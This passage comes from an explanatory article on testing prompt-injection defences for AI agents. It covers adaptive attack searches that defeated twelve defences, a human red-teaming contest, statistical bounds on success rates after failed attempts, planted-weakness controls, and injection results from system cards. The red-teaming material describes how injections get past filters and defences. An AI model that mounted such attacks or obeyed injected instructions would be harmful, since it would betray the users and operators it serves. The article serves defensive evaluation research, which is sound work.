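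The success rates also depend on the model behind the defence. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 75% of the time without a defence and between 47% and 81% with one. The lowest rate was with Spotlighting, so it may help this model somewhat, though it did nothing useful for Gemini. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini most of the time, but they didn't test this.

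Some of the filters resisted attacks but also interfered with ordinary tasks. Gemini completed 74% of these tasks without a defence but only 39% with PIGuard or Protect AI. PIGuard was the hardest filter to beat, but it's unclear whether it still would be if its developers tuned it to block fewer harmless inputs.

The study left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. An injection can't add a step to a plan that is already fixed, so the attacks would certainly have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. These designs suit fewer tasks, but where they apply, an argument about how the system works gives a stronger reason to trust them than any number of failed attacks. The defeat of all 12 tested defences therefore doesn't mean that every kind of defence fails.

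### People against the search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant defeated each challenge, including the 29 scenarios also used in the automated tests. The automated search succeeded on 69% of those 29, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

This comparison is between one run of the search and a crowd of people. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in about 75% of them, and the search beat the other two people. The search was therefore roughly as good as a skilled individual. Single runs varied a lot, so several runs with different random seeds might have closed some of the remaining gap.

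### Automating the fitting

Few defences will get a proper test if an expert has to fit every attack by hand. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could do this work on defences against adversarial examples. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of real ones from research. An agent with a stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences.

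The exercises therefore ranked the two agents in the wrong order. GPT-5.5's algorithm in *Claudini* illustrates the same problem. The benchmark's rates date from March 2025 and are probably far too low for current agents, which are much better at programming.

*Claudini* proposes an agent-designed attack as the minimum test of a defence. Designers would find this harder to prepare for than a fixed set of attacks, because the agent can write a new attack for each defence. However, the better of the two agents in *AutoAdvExBench* failed on 79% of the real defences, so surviving its attack would have been weak evidence that a defence was robust.

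### No success in 300 attempts

Suppose a team makes 300 independent attempts on a target and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, the usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 300 attempts, the bound is 0.99%, or about one success in 100 attempts. Smaller numbers of failures rule out much less:

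| Independent attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound applies only to further attempts drawn in the same way. The fixed AgentDojo template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. If it ran on the 80 cases that Nasr and colleagues used for their search, the upper bound on its success rate is 3.7%. The search succeeded 75% of the time on the same model. Both figures can be right because the search used different attacks from the template.

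Teams can also overcount their attempts. If the 300 attempts consist of ten tries in each of 30 scenarios, and all ten tries in a scenario always have the same outcome, the team has only 30 independent results and the bound is 9.5%. The candidates within one search aren't independent either, since each depends on the results of earlier ones. A complete search that tries 800 candidates and finds nothing is a single failed attempt, which is consistent with a method that succeeds up to 95% of the time. Bounding the search's success rate at 1% would take about 300 complete runs without a success, or 240,000 queries.

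A scorer that misses successful attacks weakens the bound further. If it recognises only half of them, 300 recorded failures give a bound of about 2%.

### A small failure rate over many attempts

At GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.05% failure rate against GPT-Red's direct injections, an attacker who made 10,000 independent attempts would expect five successes, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^10,000 ≈ 0.993.

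The chance is already about 50% after 1,400 attempts. An attacker with an automated search might make that many in an afternoon, though the developer may notice and block the account.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* says that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product. The successful attacks could also come from a few weak situations, as with the disguised requests to Opus 4.8. If the defence always failed in one situation out of 2,000 and never in the rest, an attacker who knew the weak situation would need only one attempt, even though 10,000 attempts in a safe one would all fail.

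The human contest may include a real example of attacks succeeding at a very low rate. With the Protect AI filter in front of GPT-5, the share of submissions that succeeded rounds to 0.0%, yet Nasr and colleagues report that people beat every challenge. If both statements are right, some submissions did succeed, but fewer than one in 2,000.

### Positive controls

A failed search may also mean that the harness is broken. Laboratories check for a broken test with a positive control, a sample that should give a positive result if the test works. For an attack harness, the control is a copy of the target with a known weakness. The harness must find that weakness before its failure on the real target can count as evidence about the target.

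The simplest control is to run the attack on the same target with its defence switched off. The AgentDojo template fails this control on GPT-5 Mini because it never works on the undefended model. Its 0% success rate against each of the seven defences that Nasr and colleagues tried on that model is therefore not evidence about how well the defences work. The evolutionary search passes, since it succeeded on 75% of cases without a defence.

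A planted weakness gives a more demanding control. To test a coding-agent harness, for instance, one group could train a copy of the agent to run a harmless marker command when a certain kind of log file contains instructions to do so. Another group, which doesn't know about the weakness, then runs the harness. If the harness finds nothing, the team can run a scripted attack that is known to work, to check whether the input arrives intact and whether the scorer records the success. If both checks pass, the search is at fault.

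Planting many weaknesses also makes it possible to estimate how much a failure should reassure anyone. Let q be the probability, before testing, that the target has a weakness of the planted kind, and let s be the share of planted weaknesses that the harness finds. If the harness then finds nothing in the real target, the probability that it has such a weakness falls to

q(1 − s) / (1 − qs).

If the probability q that the defence has a weakness is 50% before the search, and the harness finds 18 of 20 planted weaknesses, a failed search lowers that probability to 9%. If the harness finds only 4 of 20, a failed search lowers it only to 44%.

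This calculation assumes that real weaknesses are as hard to find as the planted ones. Real ones are probably harder, since people tend to plant weaknesses they can think of. In *AutoAdvExBench*, an agent that solved three quarters of the exercises failed on most of the real defences. It therefore helps to plant several kinds of weakness, including some that need a long sequence of actions or an unusual input channel, and to report results for each kind separately.

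### Injection results in system cards

Developers publish most of their own results in system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a model before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports prompt injection results against two sources of attacks. Together with the direct rate for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, they give these attack success rates:

| Test | Source of attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
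|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection, per attempt | GPT-Red | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Indirect injection, per attempt | GPT-Red | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Indirect injection, within 15 attempts | Gray Swan's contest | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The measured improvement varies widely with who wrote the attacks. Against GPT-Red, the indirect success rate fell 18-fold. The Gray Swan figures imply a fall of only about 3.5-fold, from about 2.1% to 0.6% per attempt, if attempts are independent. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to train its production models, so training may have made GPT-6 Astra better at resisting the kinds of attacks GPT-Red writes than injections in general. The two tests also use different scenarios, which could explain the gap instead.

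The Gray Swan test replays 1,810 finished attacks from its contests in early 2026. It measures how well prompts transfer from older models to GPT-6 Astra, so people who could adapt their attacks to the new model would probably succeed more than 8.5% of the time.

The jailbreak tests in the same card are more careful. Half of the prompts in each fixed test come from an attacking model that OpenAI did not use to generate training data. Another test uses held-out attackers that adapt over a conversation, and the target counts as safe only if it resists every attempt in the budget. These tests cover the model without the product's protective filters, so they measure one layer of the defence.

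Testing with held-out attackers improves on earlier practice. In December 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 with injections taken from the same data as the model's training examples, and acknowledged that the results did not show how well the model would resist new attacks. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its older injection tests because recent models passed them almost perfectly.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports results separately for each surface, meaning the kind of environment the agent works in. VentureBeat reports that injections never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. If those attempts were independent, the upper bound on that attacker's success rate per attempt is 1.5%. When the agent operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded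 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. A single average over coding and graphical interfaces would have hidden this difference between surfaces, which is the one that matters most to a customer.

The graphical results also show why it's risky to extrapolate from one attempt. If attempts were independent and each had a 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within ten tries 86% of the time, but the measured rate was still below 86% after 200 tries. Some scenarios must have been much harder than others, and in about a fifth of them every attempt failed.

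Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it reports, without the product's extra safeguards. Anthropic also uses Gray Swan's benchmark, on which Mythos 5 had the best result to date when it was released in June. An external benchmark that both companies use makes their results easier to compare, provided they report the same version, number of attempts and safeguards.

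Robustness can also decline from one model to the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI found in November that both new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks. In response, the company adjusted how readily they refuse high-risk requests. A team that builds on such a model has to repeat its tests after every update.

Government evaluators have asked for adaptive attacks and repeated attempts since at least January 2025, when the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The institute advised testers to keep developing new attacks, to report results for each kind of harmful task, and to measure success over several attempts per case. In its own tests of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. Allowing 25 attempts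 instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.
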